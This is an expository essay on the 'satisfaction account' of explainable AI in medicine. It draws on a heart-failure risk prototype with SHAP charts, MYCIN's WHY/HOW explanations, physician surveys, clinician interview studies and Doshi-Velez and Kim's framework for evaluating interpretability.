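# The satisfaction account of explainability in machine learning

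## What it means to judge explanations by user satisfaction

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems intelligible to their users. Its researchers have produced many kinds of explanation but have not agreed on a standard for telling good ones from bad. In medicine, *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) still describes an open debate about what such explanations should be based on. One possible standard is that an explanation succeeds when the people who receive it are satisfied with it. "Satisfaction account" is a descriptive label for this view, which covers several claims that are easy to confuse.

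*Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) describes a prototype for monitoring patients with heart failure. It uses seven blood values to estimate the risk that a patient will soon decompensate, meaning that the failing heart stops keeping up and the patient's condition worsens. By default, the system alerts the patient's cardiologist when the risk is above 67%, and the cardiologist may then phone the patient, change a dose or arrange admission to hospital. A bar chart accompanies the risk score and shows how far each blood value pushed the estimate up or down. NT-proBNP, a protein fragment that the heart releases under strain, is at the top of the chart.

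The prototype is not fit for clinical use, as its developers acknowledge, but hospitals already run similar software. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports on COMPOSER, a model that two emergency departments in San Diego use to warn nurses of patients at risk of severe sepsis. The alert also lists the model's top reasons for the warning.

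For such a list to be a good explanation, it may be enough that the cardiologist finds the bar chart clear and convincing. Or perhaps her opinion is irrelevant if the chart misdescribes what the software did or leads her to phone the wrong patient.

### Trained models and post hoc explanations

Older medical software followed rules that its programmers wrote. According to Beisbart and Räz (2022) in *Philosophy of science at sea*, the creators of a rule-based program fully determine its predictions, while the creators of a machine-learning system specify only how it learns to make them. The developers of the heart-failure prototype collected 173 sets of laboratory results and labelled each one by whether the patient had decompensated. A learning algorithm then used most of these examples to build the trained model, a procedure whose outputs fitted the labels, without anyone writing a rule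 about creatinine. The model takes seven numbers and outputs a probability.

A model is opaque when people cannot understand how it gets from input to output, even if nothing about it is secret. A deep neural network consists of many simple computing units in layers, and its developers can look up every number that governs those units. Beisbart and Räz explain that the developers still do not understand the network because the units interact in ways too complex to match with features that a person would recognise in the data.

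The heart-failure model is a random forest, a large set of decision trees whose outputs the software combines. Each tree works like a flowchart, checking, for example, whether NT-proBNP is above one level and, if so, whether haemoglobin is below another. A cardiologist could trace her patient's path through one small tree on paper, but she could not do this for the whole forest and keep the result in her head.

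Developers can respond to opacity by building a model simple enough to read directly, such as the single small tree, or by keeping the complicated model and adding a post hoc explanation, in which a separate method describes or approximates the model's behaviour. Someone who reads the small tree sees the actual steps that led to the output, whether or not she likes them. A post hoc explanation is separate from the model, so it can be clear and attractive but still wrong about the model. Haas and colleagues chose post hoc methods for their study because these leave the model's predictive performance intact, although they recommend directly readable models where feasible.

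A feature-importance score, one of two kinds of post hoc explanation common in this literature, measures how much one input contributed to an output. SHAP, a widely used method for computing such scores, uses a calculation from game theory. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) describes it as dividing a total payout among players according to their contributions. Here the players are the blood values, and their scores add up to the difference between this patient's predicted risk and the model's average prediction.

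A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to the inputs that would have changed the model's output. For example, the model would have rated a patient as low risk if their NT-proBNP had been lower. The explanation only describes how the model behaves, so a doctor may be unable to make the change, and making it may not help the patient. One cardiologist who saw the prototype's counterfactuals objected that a sodium value of 155 "would be incompatible with life", and worried that a doctor might order a transfusion just to raise a patient's haemoglobin.

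### The account and the claims inside it

According to the satisfaction account, an explanation of a machine-learning system is good to the extent that it satisfies the system's users. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman et al., 2018) defines satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand the system or process. The paper's questionnaire, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, has become a common starting point for user studies.

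Haas and colleagues built their interviews around that scale. They showed 15 heart-care professionals in Germany, most of them cardiologists, three explanations of the same prediction for the same patient: the SHAP bar chart, a table of counterfactuals, and a short rule from a method called Anchors, which gives conditions on a few inputs under which the model makes that prediction. Twelve of the 15 ranked the bar chart first, and ten ranked the rule last. On the satisfaction account, the chart is the best of the three explanations for this group, regardless of how accurately the chart or the rule describes the random forest. But two participants liked the rule best, so anyone who holds the account has to either say whether the rule is the better explanation for those two or give a way to combine different users' opinions.

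Someone who judges explanations by satisfaction may have any of three claims in mind:

- **The constitutive claim:** satisfying users is what being a good explanation consists in.
- **The measurement claim:** satisfaction is a usable measure of some other quality, such as understanding, which is harder to observe.
- **The practical claim:** designers should aim at satisfaction because it gets software used.

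Published work does not always make clear which of these claims it relies on. *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments* (2019) proposes asking users how satisfied they are with a decision under different explanations, then generating the explanations that raise their satisfaction. This makes satisfaction the design target, which fits both the constitutive claim and the practical one. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2018) lists satisfaction among the established measures for evaluating explanations, which suggests that satisfaction is evidence of some other quality, as measures normally are.

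The constitutive claim has some support in the philosophy of science. Kim's (2018) *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* contrasts theories that define an explanation as the correct answer to a why-question with pragmatic theories, which define it as a good answer to give a particular audience. For example, a genetics paper can explain Down's syndrome correctly but be useless to a kindergartner who asks about his brother's condition. Kim thinks explanations of AI systems need a pragmatic theory, since there is little point in explaining a system in a way its users cannot understand.

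An audience's approval doesn't settle whether an explanation is good. Kim asks why, if the only aim were to make more oncologists trust a diagnostic system, we shouldn't give them a "hypnotizing explanation". Kim considers a listener's report that an explanation was good too subjective, and thinks it is better to test whether the listener can answer questions about what would have happened had things been different. *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, by Mahon, Ford and Hackett, makes the quality of an explanation depend partly on the listener's prior beliefs, but not on whether the listener is satisfied.

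Hoffman and colleagues wrote the questionnaire, but they do not hold the constitutive claim either. They reserve the word "goodness" for qualities such as clarity and precision, which independent judges can assess without knowing the user's situation. They point out that an explanation can be good in this sense and still leave its users unsatisfied. An explanation can also satisfy users without being good in this sense. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a user may prefer an explanation that is simple and perhaps even misleading, as long as it helps them avoid error.

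### How the claims come apart

Each of the three claims could be true of the heart-failure system while the other two were false.

If only the constitutive claim is true, the bar chart is a good explanation simply because the cardiologists like it. Their ratings might still not be evidence of anything else. The doctors who rate the chart most highly might be no better than their colleagues at predicting how the model would respond to a lower potassium value. The chart might also not increase adoption, because the alerts come so often that staff switch them off.

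Suppose instead that a good explanation is one that leaves the cardiologist understanding the model, and that doctors who understand it better also tend to report more satisfaction. Then only the measurement claim is true. Satisfaction indicates that an explanation is good but doesn't make it good. The hospital could use a short satisfaction questionnaire instead of a long test of understanding, much as a nurse takes a temperature to check for infection. Whether the hospital adopts the system might depend entirely on its budget rather than on the doctors' satisfaction.

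The practical claim would stand alone if the cardiologists liked the chart because bar charts are familiar and because NT-proBNP ranks first, as they expected. They would like it just as much if SHAP had misdescribed the forest, so their satisfaction would measure nothing of interest, and the chart might be a poor explanation. It would still persuade them to keep the alerts on. If the predictions were accurate, patients would benefit, and the benefit would come from the predictions.

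The San Diego sepsis model shows how hard it is to tell from outcomes which of these situations holds. Before launch, the hospital's team surveyed nurses about their needs and revised the alert in response to user feedback. In the five months after launch, nurses closed only about 5.9% of alerts without acknowledging them. Over the same period, 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% that Boussina and colleagues' statistical model projected without the software. The study was not randomised and did not compare the alert with a version that left out the reasons, so it offers some evidence that a well-received alert can help patients but no evidence about what the listed reasons contributed.

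An experiment in which satisfied users fail a comprehension test counts against satisfaction as a measure of understanding. It doesn't refute the constitutive claim that satisfying users is what makes an explanation good, since a defender can reply that the explanation was good anyway. But that reply makes it harder to see why anyone should want good explanations. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) examined whether satisfaction ratings can separate actionable explanations, which tell users something they can apply to the task, from placebic ones, which look like explanations but have no useful content. Users were satisfied with the placebic explanations too.

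*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) reports that clinicians generally rated SHAP the most understandable and actionable of three methods, and that on average they followed the AI's predictions 86% of the time. The paper treats the 86% figure as a possible sign of overreliance, which means following a system's advice when it is wrong. The figure alone cannot establish overreliance, because some of the advice the clinicians followed may have been correct. It does show that clinicians can like an explanation and follow the system without anyone having learned whether the explanation was good.

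Satisfaction probably measures some qualities of an explanation better than others. The cardiologist's dissatisfaction with the sodium value reflected a real defect that a doctor can spot from medical knowledge. Similarly, *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) found that the strongest predictors of users' overall satisfaction were trust and how feasible they found the suggested change.

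The cardiologist cannot, however, see how the random forest works. Haas and colleagues asked each participant what the explanation revealed about the accuracy or reliability of the prediction, and nine of the 15 said something positive about the bar chart. Yet a SHAP chart shows how much each factor contributed to one prediction, not how often such predictions are right. The participants may have reasoned that a model which weighs the expected factors is probably dependable, since ten of them remarked that the chart agreed with their clinical judgement. That inference is sensible if the chart describes the model correctly, but the participants cannot determine whether it does from their own satisfaction with it.

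### The rival standards

Four other standards compete with satisfaction, and the first three also supply candidates for the "other quality" that satisfaction might measure.

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends understanding as the standard. By this standard, a system is explainable when it comes with an explanation that puts the people concerned in a position to understand why it made its decision. Fidelity is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did to reach its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this faithfulness and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use the standard of decision value, which is the improvement that an explanation can be expected to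 bring to a specified decision, such as whether to call a patient in.

*The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) discusses tested reliability as an alternative to post hoc explanation in medicine. This standard requires evidence that the model's predictions are right often enough in the setting where doctors will use them. A cardiologist who had that evidence and wanted nothing more could do without the bar chart.

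## Physicians' reluctance to use decision-support software, and the argument from adoption

Developers of early medical software doubted that doctors would use software that didn't explain its advice, however accurate it was. Researchers had worked since the 1960s on clinical decision support, software that advises clinicians on diagnosis, prognosis or treatment, but their systems had few users. Shortliffe and Clancey write in *Anticipating the Second Decade* that the medical profession had heard the potential of clinical computing praised for more than ten years without seeing one such system gain wide acceptance. Attempts to solve this problem are an early source of the practical claim that designers should aim at satisfaction because it gets software used.

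### MYCIN and its explanations

In the 1970s a team at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on which antibiotics to give a patient with a serious infection, often before a laboratory had identified the organism. Its medical knowledge consisted largely of rules that the team developed by discussing difficult cases with infectious-disease specialists. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) includes a rule that if an organism is round and Gram-negative, meaning that it does not hold a standard laboratory stain, there is strong evidence that it is the bacterium *Neisseria*. The rule carries the number 0.8, which measures how firmly to believe the conclusion when both conditions definitely hold.

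MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it searched for rules that could identify one, checked whether their conditions held, and prompted the doctor for any missing facts. Each question therefore came from a rule, which the doctor could see in English by typing WHY.

In one consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, MYCIN prompts the doctor to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program responds that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It lists what it has already established: the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule it is applying gives strong evidence for the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. The doctor types WHY again and learns that the program needs the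 category to identify the organism. A second command, HOW, shows where a fact came from. For the finding about oxygen, MYCIN cites another rule, and for the Gram stain, it cites the doctor's earlier answer to question 11.

Unlike the bar chart in the heart-failure prototype, these explanations were translations of the rules MYCIN used to reach its conclusions. No separate method had to guess what the program had done, so making the explanations faithful took almost no extra work. However, the team originally wrote the final choice of drugs as ordinary program code, and *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* acknowledges that MYCIN could not at first justify its treatments the way it justified its diagnoses. The rules also left out the medical reasons that made them true, so a student could read that a round, Gram-negative organism is probably *Neisseria* and not know why. An explanation can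 thus describe a program's reasoning correctly without satisfying the person who asked for it.

MYCIN's developers at Stanford did not originally set out to study explanation. As they recall in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language Lisp so that he could find errors. His colleagues noticed that an English version would partly justify the program's questions to a doctor. In 1973 Anthony Gorry, who had worked on a kidney-disease program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published an essay arguing that experts could not use and improve a program directly unless it explained its reasons in terms they understood. Gorry wanted experts to be able to correct faulty steps, and the Stanford team applied his point to the doctors who would eventually receive the advice. Over the next two years,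 Randall Davis developed the debugging command into WHY and HOW.

By 1974 the team had listed seven conditions that a consultation program had to meet before doctors would accept it. One was that the program should explain enough of its reasoning for the doctor to decide whether to follow its recommendation. Others were that it should meet a real clinical need and be fast and easy to use. The developers say they based their view of what doctors demanded largely on their own intuitions and on watching earlier programs fail.

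### Good advice that never reached the ward

The developers evaluated MYCIN's advice more thoroughly than its explanations. In two early studies, specialists approved of about 75% of its recommendations for bloodstream infections. According to *The Problem of Evaluation*, the team found this figure hard to interpret. The specialists knew they were assessing a computer and may have judged it more harshly than they would have judged a colleague. Also, nobody knew what score a human expert would have received.

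In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues solved both problems by hiding who had written each prescription. They collected ten prescriptions for each of ten difficult meningitis cases. One came from MYCIN, one was the treatment the patient had actually received, and the rest came from five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing that a computer had produced any of them.

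The specialists found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. The faculty members averaged 55.5%, and the best reached 62.5%. The treatments the patients received scored 57.5%, the resident 45% and the student 30%. MYCIN's drugs also covered the treatable organism in every case, whereas the student missed it in three. The sample was only ten cases, and the specialists often disagreed. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN had, while the other four wanted a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. Still, the study gives good evidence that MYCIN could prescribe for meningitis about as well as Stanford's specialists.

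The evaluation provides no evidence about the explanations, since the raters saw only prescriptions. Yu and colleagues list the program's acceptability to practising doctors as one of the open questions.

MYCIN never entered routine use. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* reports that the program's ability to explain itself had seemed likely to make it more acceptable, but that its developers expected doctors to reject it for "mundane reasons". Most doctors were content with how they already chose antibiotics. To get MYCIN's advice, a doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type in laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. With pauses between questions, a consultation could last 30 minutes to an hour. Two of the project's medical experts were leaving, money for extending the rules was hard to find, and the team had become more interested in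 new computer-science problems. Work on the program stopped in late 1978, and new antibiotics soon made its knowledge outdated.

MYCIN's developers never offered it to doctors for everyday work, so its lack of use does not show that doctors rejected a program that explained itself. But the developers judged that expert advice and a faithful explanation would not be enough to get doctors to use a system. They designed their next system, ONCOCIN, around the routine of a cancer clinic. It replaced a paper form that doctors already had to complete, and using it took five to seven minutes at the terminal. The Stanford clinic began limited use of it in May 1981.

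The developers remained convinced that explanations were crucial, and thought doctors had rejected earlier statistical programs largely because they lacked them. They admitted that they could not prove this without a controlled study in a working clinic. They had relied on intuition until 1980, when they decided to ask doctors directly.

### A survey of physicians' attitudes

Teach and Shortliffe's *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981) reports the answers of 146 doctors. Of these, 85 had registered for a Stanford course on computing in medicine. The other 61 were Stanford faculty or affiliated doctors in the surrounding community who had not registered, and made up 41% of those who received the questionnaire. Nearly half of the 146 had no experience with computers.

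The questionnaire had three scales. The acceptance scale listed eight uses of computers in medicine, from keeping records to standing in for doctors in underserved areas. The expectation scale had 17 statements about how consultation systems would affect medical practice. The demand scale, which matters most here, had 15 statements about what such systems should be able to do, each rated from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The doctors' average ratings for 11 of those statements were as follows.

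| A consultation system should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| improve the cost efficiency of tests and therapies | 0.85 |
| learn automatically from medical experts | 0.84 |
| display common sense | 0.75 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
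| demand little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

Explanation came first and the two statements about accuracy came near the bottom, but this does not show that doctors cared more about explanations than about correct advice. Both statements about accuracy were demands that the system *never* be wrong, which no doctor would ask of a colleague. The 15 statements did not include a demand that the system be right as often as a specialist, which the doctors might have rated above everything else. Teach and Shortliffe advise developers that doctors will accept a system that performs as well as a human expert, provided that it can also explain itself and interact with them naturally.

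On average, the doctors surveyed accepted five or six of the eight uses of computers, and they did not expect consultation systems to reduce the need for specialists or damage their standing with patients. Teach and Shortliffe say that the results counter the common impression that doctors resist such systems. On this reading, doctors resisted software that would replace them or issue verdicts. They were more willing to accept aids to clinical practice than the automation of work they traditionally did themselves.

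Teach and Shortliffe go further and predict that doctors will reject a system that gives its advice dogmatically, even if its diagnoses are impressively accurate. That may be true, but the evidence for it consists of opinions about software that few of the respondents could have used. The sample is also narrow. Almost all of the doctors on the course were academics or had academic affiliations, and the comparison group came from a similar population, so Teach and Shortliffe caution in a note that they cannot generalise with certainty to American doctors as a whole. (Elsewhere in the same paper they see no reason to expect a national survey to differ markedly. The note is the safer guide.)

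Their design advice comes close to the satisfaction account. They write that a system should justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive", and should preferably adapt its explanations to each user's needs and background knowledge. They do not add that the explanation should be true to the program's reasoning. With a system like MYCIN they hardly needed to, since the explanation came from the rules the program had used. A developer who follows the same advice today, with an opaque model and a separate post hoc explanation method, could produce an explanation that is understandable and persuasive but misdescribes the model.

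### The argument from adoption

The reasoning behind this advice has become a standard case for explainable AI in medicine. It runs in three steps:

1. Accurate software does not help patients if clinicians do not use it.
2. Clinicians do not use software whose advice they cannot question.
3. Therefore software has to offer explanations that clinicians accept if it is to succeed.

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, describes the same reasoning in current research. Clinicians hesitate to use accurate and reliable systems, so patients miss the expected benefits, and researchers develop post hoc explanations hoping to make clinicians more willing to use the systems. Appeals to what doctors will accept have become common, and the computer scientist Zachary Lipton has complained about them.

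The first step is hard to dispute for software that only gives advice, but showing that doctors use the software falls well short of showing that it helps. Shortliffe and Clancey list seven things developers should demonstrate about a consultation system: that doctors need it, that it performs like an expert, that it is usable, that doctors accept it, that it changes how they manage patients, that patients are better off, and that it is worth its cost. Acceptance is only one of the seven, and it is tested by whether doctors keep using the system when they are free to ignore it. A doctor could keep using it while thinking little of its explanations, or admire the explanations but stop using it because the terminal is in another building.

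The second step is a factual claim about clinicians that MYCIN's history does not establish. Doctors did not adopt early software that could not explain its advice, but much of that software was also slow and inconvenient. The survey shows that doctors in 1980 said explanations were important. Neither source compares doctors' use of the same system with and without explanations.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) give the strongest modern version of the argument in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. The philosopher Alex John London holds that a blanket preference for simple models over more accurate ones is a "lethal prejudice" because it harms patients' health. Hatherley and colleagues reply that clinicians may prefer a system they can understand to a more accurate one they cannot. If that preference is widespread, clinicians may reject or avoid the opaque system, and its extra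 accuracy will be wasted. Designers then have a reason to build the interpretable system even if the clinicians' preference is a prejudice.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease their doctors would miss without help. An opaque model would detect it in 900 of them, but doctors consult the model for only 40% of patients, so it catches 360 cases. A simpler model would detect only 800, but doctors consult it for 70% of patients, so it catches 560. If doctors act on every detection and we ignore false alarms, the less accurate model does more good. The opaque model would do more good only if doctors consulted it for more than about 62% of patients.

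This version's strength is that it holds even if doctors are wrong, since a designer who thinks their preference foolish can still do better by accommodating it. But the gap in use has to be real and difficult to close in other ways. A hospital might persuade its staff to consult the opaque model by publishing the model's results or by putting its output where they already look. Teach and Shortliffe offer a little evidence that teaching doctors about the technology does not remove the demand for explanation. Among the half of the course participants who answered the questionnaire again afterwards, average demands rose from 0.44 to 0.72 and kept the same order of importance. However, the teachers were developers of consultation systems, so their course may have encouraged these demands.

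Hatherley and colleagues also argue that clinicians may be justified in their preference. Better predictions do not necessarily make patients healthier, because a clinician has to interpret each prediction and decide what to do about it. They cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice even after seeing it perform well. People are more prone to this when they find the program opaque. In this second argument, the standard is patients' health, and clinicians' attitudes matter only because they affect it.

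### A reason for designers or a definition of a good explanation

Even if the argument from adoption succeeds completely, it establishes only that designers have a reason to satisfy clinicians. The constitutive claim, that being a good explanation consists in satisfying users, requires a further premise that the argument does not provide.

Manufacturers have good reason to sweeten children's medicine, because a syrup cannot cure a child who spits it out. But sweetness does not make a medicine good. If a syrup contains the wrong drug, sweetening it makes matters worse because the child will swallow more of it. Similarly, a persuasive explanation can make inaccurate software more harmful by leading physicians to use it more.

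A defender of the satisfaction account could reply that this comparison misidentifies the explanation's role, since the software is the drug and the explanation is the sugar that makes it easier to take. If the purpose of an explanation is to get clinicians to use good software, then an explanation that satisfies them has done its job. This reply is better than it may seem, since many things, such as knives, are good simply because they perform their function well.

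The argument from adoption has two problems. First, if the function of an explanation is to get software used, then explanations should be judged by adoption, and satisfaction matters only as far as it leads to adoption. A chart that cardiologists liked would be a failure if they never used the program. Second, MYCIN's developers, who cared a great deal about adoption, did not think that explanations had only this function. In *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* they list understanding, debugging and education as well as acceptance and persuasion. In their 1974 list, they say that an explanation should let doctors decide *whether* to follow the advice. Sometimes a doctor who types WHY will find a rule that does not fit the patient and ignore the recommendation, and the explanation will have worked as intended.

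Hatherley and colleagues do not defend the constitutive claim, and they criticize post hoc explanations. They argue that such explanations only approximate the model and often leave out most of what a clinician needs. If software highlights part of a breast scan, the highlighting gives a doctor who disagrees with the software's verdict little more reason to accept it. Yet their argument from preference cannot by itself exclude such explanations. If clinicians liked a misleading chart and refused to use the software without it, designers would have the same kind of reason to supply the chart. Anyone who thinks designers should not supply it must appeal to another standard, such as fidelity or the effect on patients.

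Holm argues that debates about whether clinicians trust opaque systems are often really about whether clinicians would be *justified* in using the output. A survey of clinicians' preferences can help predict which software they will use, but it cannot establish whether they ought to rely on it.

The argument from adoption therefore supports the practical claim but does not affect the other two. How strongly it supports the practical claim depends on what clinicians want.

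### What clinicians say they want

Researchers have kept asking clinicians this question, mostly in small interview studies. For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten clinicians from the intensive care unit and emergency department of a children's hospital in Toronto. The intensive-care clinicians imagined an alarm warning of a possible cardiac arrest within minutes that they had not suspected. The emergency clinicians imagined a patient who looked well but whom the software ranked as high-risk.

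The clinicians saw explanations chiefly as a way to justify their own decisions to others, such as patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which features of the patient had driven the prediction, how certain the model was, and what had changed in the patient's condition. They found examples of similar patients less useful when time was short. They would tolerate a model that fell short in accuracy if it was clear why it did so. These findings resemble those of the Stanford survey, but Tonekaboni and colleagues also found that whether clinicians would keep using a system depended on whether it repeatedly proved right about their own patients. Most participants already knew something about machine learning, and the researchers left open whether meeting these requirements would lead to sustained use.

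Accuracy is more prominent in more recent interviews. For *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 British clinicians about software that reads electrocardiograms, the traces of the heart's electrical activity. Most distrusted the software they had because, they said, it made too many mistakes. One called it "wildly inaccurate", and several had learned during their training to ignore it. A junior doctor described the terror of seeing the machine report a heart attack that the doctor could not find on the trace.

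When asked about future AI, most of the clinicians did not mind whether they could understand how it reached its decisions, as long as it was highly accurate. One emergency doctor wanted "to know less", because clinicians already have too much to deal with. A few disagreed and thought an explanation would help them trust the software, learn its weaknesses or reassure patients that their doctors understood it.

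This is a difficulty for the second step of the argument from adoption, because these clinicians say they would use software that they could not question, but it does not refute the step. The high accuracy was hypothetical, and the study defined explainability very strictly, as the ability to comprehend every step by which an algorithm produces its output. Someone can do without that and still want to know which part of the trace looks abnormal. The clinicians liked a display that coloured the trace to show where the software had found a problem, and it seemed less important to them that the colours came from an explainable, rule-based method. One participant said that the highlighting "automatically adds weight to whatever conclusion it draws". A display with this effect could win users whether or not the conclusion was correct.

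Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, tested how much clinicians cared about the content of an explanation. They interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units and showed them a prototype that could warn up to eight hours ahead that a patient might deteriorate. For each patient, they showed two lists of the three main factors behind the same prediction, each from a different post hoc method. In one case, the first method's leading factor matched the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, and none of the second method's factors did.

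The disagreement did not greatly trouble the participants. Several said that they trusted an accurate prediction more than an accurate explanation, and that they would examine the patient after an alert in any case. They found explanations most helpful when the explanations matched their own view of the patient. One senior doctor preferred one list because "it fits with my ground truth". Like the cardiologists who found that the bar chart matched their clinical judgement, this doctor could not tell from this agreement whether the list described the model correctly.

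The participants' tolerance may have limits that the study could not reveal, since the researchers chose only cases in which the prediction was correct. A nurse who accepts a strange explanation for a true alarm might be less tolerant after a false one. Rahman and colleagues also conclude that explanations matter most for establishing trust at the start and become less important as clinicians gain experience with a system. This is plausible and agrees with the Toronto interviews, but none of the participants had worked with AI-driven decision support and the researchers did not follow them over time, so the conclusion is largely a forecast. Experiments on clinicians' actual decisions provide a different kind of evidence from interviews, which record what clinicians expect to do.

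These studies are too small, and the clinicians and tasks too varied, to show that opinion has shifted since 1980, but they do show that clinicians' preferences vary. Participants in the Australian study thought that junior staff would need explanations more than senior staff, and that explanations matter more for a difficult diagnosis than for allocating a bed. Half of them asked for explanations that were simple, concise and optional. Because the argument from adoption rests on what clinicians want, its advice has to vary too. For the emergency doctor who wants to know less, it gives designers a reason to leave the explanation out.

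## Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme for evaluating explanations

Clinicians can say what they want from an explanation, but their answers don't give researchers a common way to compare explanation methods. Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard and Been Kim of Google Brain proposed a scheme for doing so in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). (The paper on "hypnotizing" explanations is by a different Kim.) Most of the paper counts against reading their scheme as a formal version of the satisfaction account, though the scheme does have researchers test explanations on people, and a few passages fit that reading.

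### The definition and the complaint

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to ...". They took most of this wording from a dictionary entry for "interpret" and added "to a human". They concede that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive and hope to reach working definitions through experiments instead.

Merry, Riddle and Warren (2021), in *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence*, object that this definition leaves "explain" and "understandable" undefined. They also ask who must find the explanation understandable, since a doctor may easily read a risk formula that the patient needs the doctor's help to understand. They want researchers to state the purpose, audience and language of an explanation before evaluating it. Doshi-Velez and Kim partly anticipate this by listing the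 user's expertise among the factors that may change which explanations work best, but their definition refers only to "a human".

Doshi-Velez and Kim criticize how researchers were arguing that their systems were interpretable. Some showed that a system was useful in an application and inferred that it must be interpretable. Others declared a type of model, such as a list of rules, interpretable and then wrote an algorithm to find the best model of that type. Doshi-Velez and Kim think both approaches rely on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it".

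Doshi-Velez and Kim accept that such judgements have face validity, meaning that they seem right on inspection, and that humans are the right inspectors. But a researcher who relies on these judgements can't tell whether two rule lists are equally interpretable, or how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few typical examples.

Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017) made the point with a game in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a conference tutorial based on the paper. The audience had to follow an imaginary input, which included a kangaroo, a sunny day and a conference in Australia, through a decision tree. When they reached the answer, they had to perform an action, such as clapping or stomping. One tree had three questions and a later one had more than twenty. Kim and Doshi-Velez then asked whether anyone could explain the overall logic of the large tree. Researchers often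 call decision trees interpretable, and Kim admits in the slides to having made similar claims.

### When a problem is incompletely specified

Doshi-Velez and Kim think some systems don't need explanations. Software that sorts mail by postal code or keeps aircraft from colliding works without them, either because its errors matter little or because people have studied and tested it enough to trust it.

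Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that explanations become necessary when the formal statement of the problem is incomplete. One of their examples is a clinical system that aims to control cholesterol but ignores whether patients will keep taking the treatment. Such a system might recommend a drug with unpleasant side effects. The recommendation would be excellent by the system's measure, and more data on cholesterol would not correct it, because the measure leaves out something the doctors care about. If an explanation listed what went into the recommendation, a doctor could notice that side effects were missing.

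Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. An engineer who is uncertain exactly where a missile is can still calculate the margin of error, which nobody can do for a consideration they forgot to include.

Software needs explanations because its designers may have left something out. Unlike the argument from adoption, this reason would hold even if every clinician were happy to use the software without explanations.

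### Three kinds of evaluation

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users on the real task. To evaluate the heart-failure prototype's bar chart this way, a hospital could give some cardiologists alerts with the chart and others alerts without it, then compare their decisions and their patients' outcomes. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend comparing the software's explanations with ones written by people. They consider success in such a test strong evidence because the test measures how well the software serves its purpose.

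Application-grounded evaluation also takes the most effort, since it requires experts' time and careful experimental design. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that its results make it hard to compare studies. An easier variant has the experts do only part of the task. *Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities* recommends application-grounded evaluation for medical AI because data scientists may not know what makes a good explanation for healthcare professionals.

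Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people, often lay people, on a simplified task that keeps the essential features of the real one. Researchers can recruit many participants at low cost and control conditions they couldn't control on a hospital ward. To learn which explanations work for someone in a hurry, they could give volunteers abstract puzzles and a time limit. The results would concern hurried people in general and might not hold for an intensive-care nurse, since simplified tasks can mislead.

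Functionally-grounded evaluation scores explanations by a formal property, such as the number of rules or the depth of a tree, without testing them on people. It is fast, cheap and needs no approval from an ethics board. Doshi-Velez and Kim think it suits methods that are still immature, questions that would be unethical to test on people, and types of model that human experiments have already validated. Without those experiments, a developer who cuts a model from ten features to five has shown only that it has fewer features. Kim and Doshi-Velez ask in their slides whether the model with five would save more patients.

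Doshi-Velez and Kim's main advice to researchers is that the evaluation should match the claim. By this rule, the interviews with German cardiologists can support a claim about which explanation the cardiologists preferred. A claim that the bar chart improves treatment needs an application-grounded test.

### The human-grounded tasks

A simplified test involves no patients, so researchers can't judge an explanation by its effect on patients' health. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three tasks to use instead, which a toy model with invented thresholds can illustrate.

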